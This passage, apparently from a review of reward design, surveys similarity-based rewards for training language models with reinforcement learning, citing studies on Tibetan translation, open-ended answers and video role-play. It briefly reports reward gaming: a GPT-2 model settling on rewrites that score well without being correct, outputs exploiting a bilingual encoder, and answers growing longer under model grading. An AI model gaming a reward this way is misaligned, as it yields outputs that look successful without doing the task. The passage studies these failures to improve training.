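A similarity reward gives partial credit, which helps when a model almost never produces an exact match. In *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, Plashchinsky (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on five simple tasks, such as naming opposites and copying sentences. The reward was the cosine similarity to an answer from GPT-4o mini. This reward rose on all five tasks during training, while a reward given only for correct answers stayed close to zero. But a rising similarity score doesn't show that the answers became correct. On the task of turning a positive sentence into a negative one, the reward jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there while the model's output became almost deterministic. The model had apparently settled on a few rewrites that scored reasonably well.

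Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, combined embedding similarity with code to teach Qwen3-4B Tibetan. Their encoder represents both Tibetan and Chinese, so text that mixed the two could still score well. To prevent this, they added a coded rule that checks which script the model writes in. When the reward combined similarity and BLEU, adding the rule raised the average similarity to the reference translations from 0.23 to 0.62. Similarity and the rule without BLEU scored highest, at 0.72, although this measure favours a reward based on similarity.

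Training the model to imitate the reference translations worked even better, with a similarity of 0.83. GPT-5.2 preferred these translations in 59.2% of comparisons and those from reinforcement learning in 33.5%. For headlines, which can be good in many ways, it preferred reinforcement learning by 51.2% to 35.1%. In the translation experiment, the model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its ability in Chinese. The researchers credit the semantic reward, but they also used a learning rate for reinforcement learning 40 times lower than for imitation, which could explain the difference.

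Similarity rewards can make a model worse at writing longer answers. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen2.5 models on open-ended questions and had GPT-4 rate the results from 1 to 5. One reward was BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words in the answer and the reference.

| Reward | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
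|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 |

PrefBERT is a small model that reads the answer and the reference together. The researchers trained it on about 19,000 rated answers, so it learned which differences matter to raters. The references may be part of the problem with BERTScore. Many came from a Reddit forum, and directly training the larger model to imitate the references lowered its rating to 2.59. In a different application, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trained a model to reconstruct texts from another model's internal activity. Training on BERTScore alone slightly reduced how much source information the reconstructions preserved.

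Other systems use similarity only for the part of an answer that code can't check. *IRIS* (2026), which trains models on mathematics in several languages, gives 2 points for the exact final answer and a smaller, weighted reward for reasoning that resembles a reference solution. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) trains a model to write consensus statements that resist hidden instructions in its input. Its similarity reward is the statement's similarity to the intended statement minus its similarity to an average of 3,000 others, much like the neutral baseline for images. A separate rule gives 1 point if the statement matches the majority's view.

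### Matching text to video

The output can also be text about a video. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, trained a vision-language model to play film characters. The model watches a clip, describes it, reasons about it and then writes the character's next line. If $u$ is CLIP's vector for the description and $v_j$ its vector for frame $j$, the reward for the description is

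$$r_{\text{vis}}=\max_j\,v_j\cdot u.$$

A description of one striking frame can earn the full reward even if it leaves out the rest of the clip. This reward still worked slightly better than splitting the description into sentences and averaging each sentence's best matches.

Three other rewards covered the format, the BERTScore of the spoken line, and how much the description and reasoning helped a fixed model predict the true next line. GPT-5-mini scored the results out of 100. Removing the CLIP reward lowered the visual accuracy score from 74.3 to 73.0 and the overall average from 73.1 to 72.4. Removing the prediction reward lowered the average to 69.9. With all four weights at 1.0, visual accuracy was 74.1, but raising the BERTScore weight to 1.2 reduced it to 71.4. The main results come from a single training run, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

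### What carries over from robotics

As in robotics, a designer has to train on a reward to find out what it does, even when the code is short and readable and its aim is plausible, as with the three ruinous mathematics rewards. Readable code also helps only if someone checks it. In *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), three supposedly different rewards, including one labelled "exact match", turned out to run the same unit tests on programming tasks.

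Missing state variables matter much less when training language models, because two different answers always differ as text, so some program could tell them apart. That program is hard to write when the goal is a clear explanation or a good headline. Facts about the outside world can still be missing, so most of these checks need a reference answer or a set of tests.

A model that receives one undiscounted reward per answer also can't collect a bonus repeatedly, as the robot did by holding the drawer at 90%. But it can still exploit length in other ways. Feng and colleagues found that models trained on GPT-5's grades wrote answers about 30% longer than models trained partly on rules.

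In training language models, similarity rewards lose one of their main advantages, which is that they need no examples of success. A robot can use the same sentence, "the drawer is fully open", in every run, but a language model needs a separate reference answer for every question. A designer who already has those references can also train the model to imitate them, which worked better than similarity rewards for Tibetan translation and worse for headlines.
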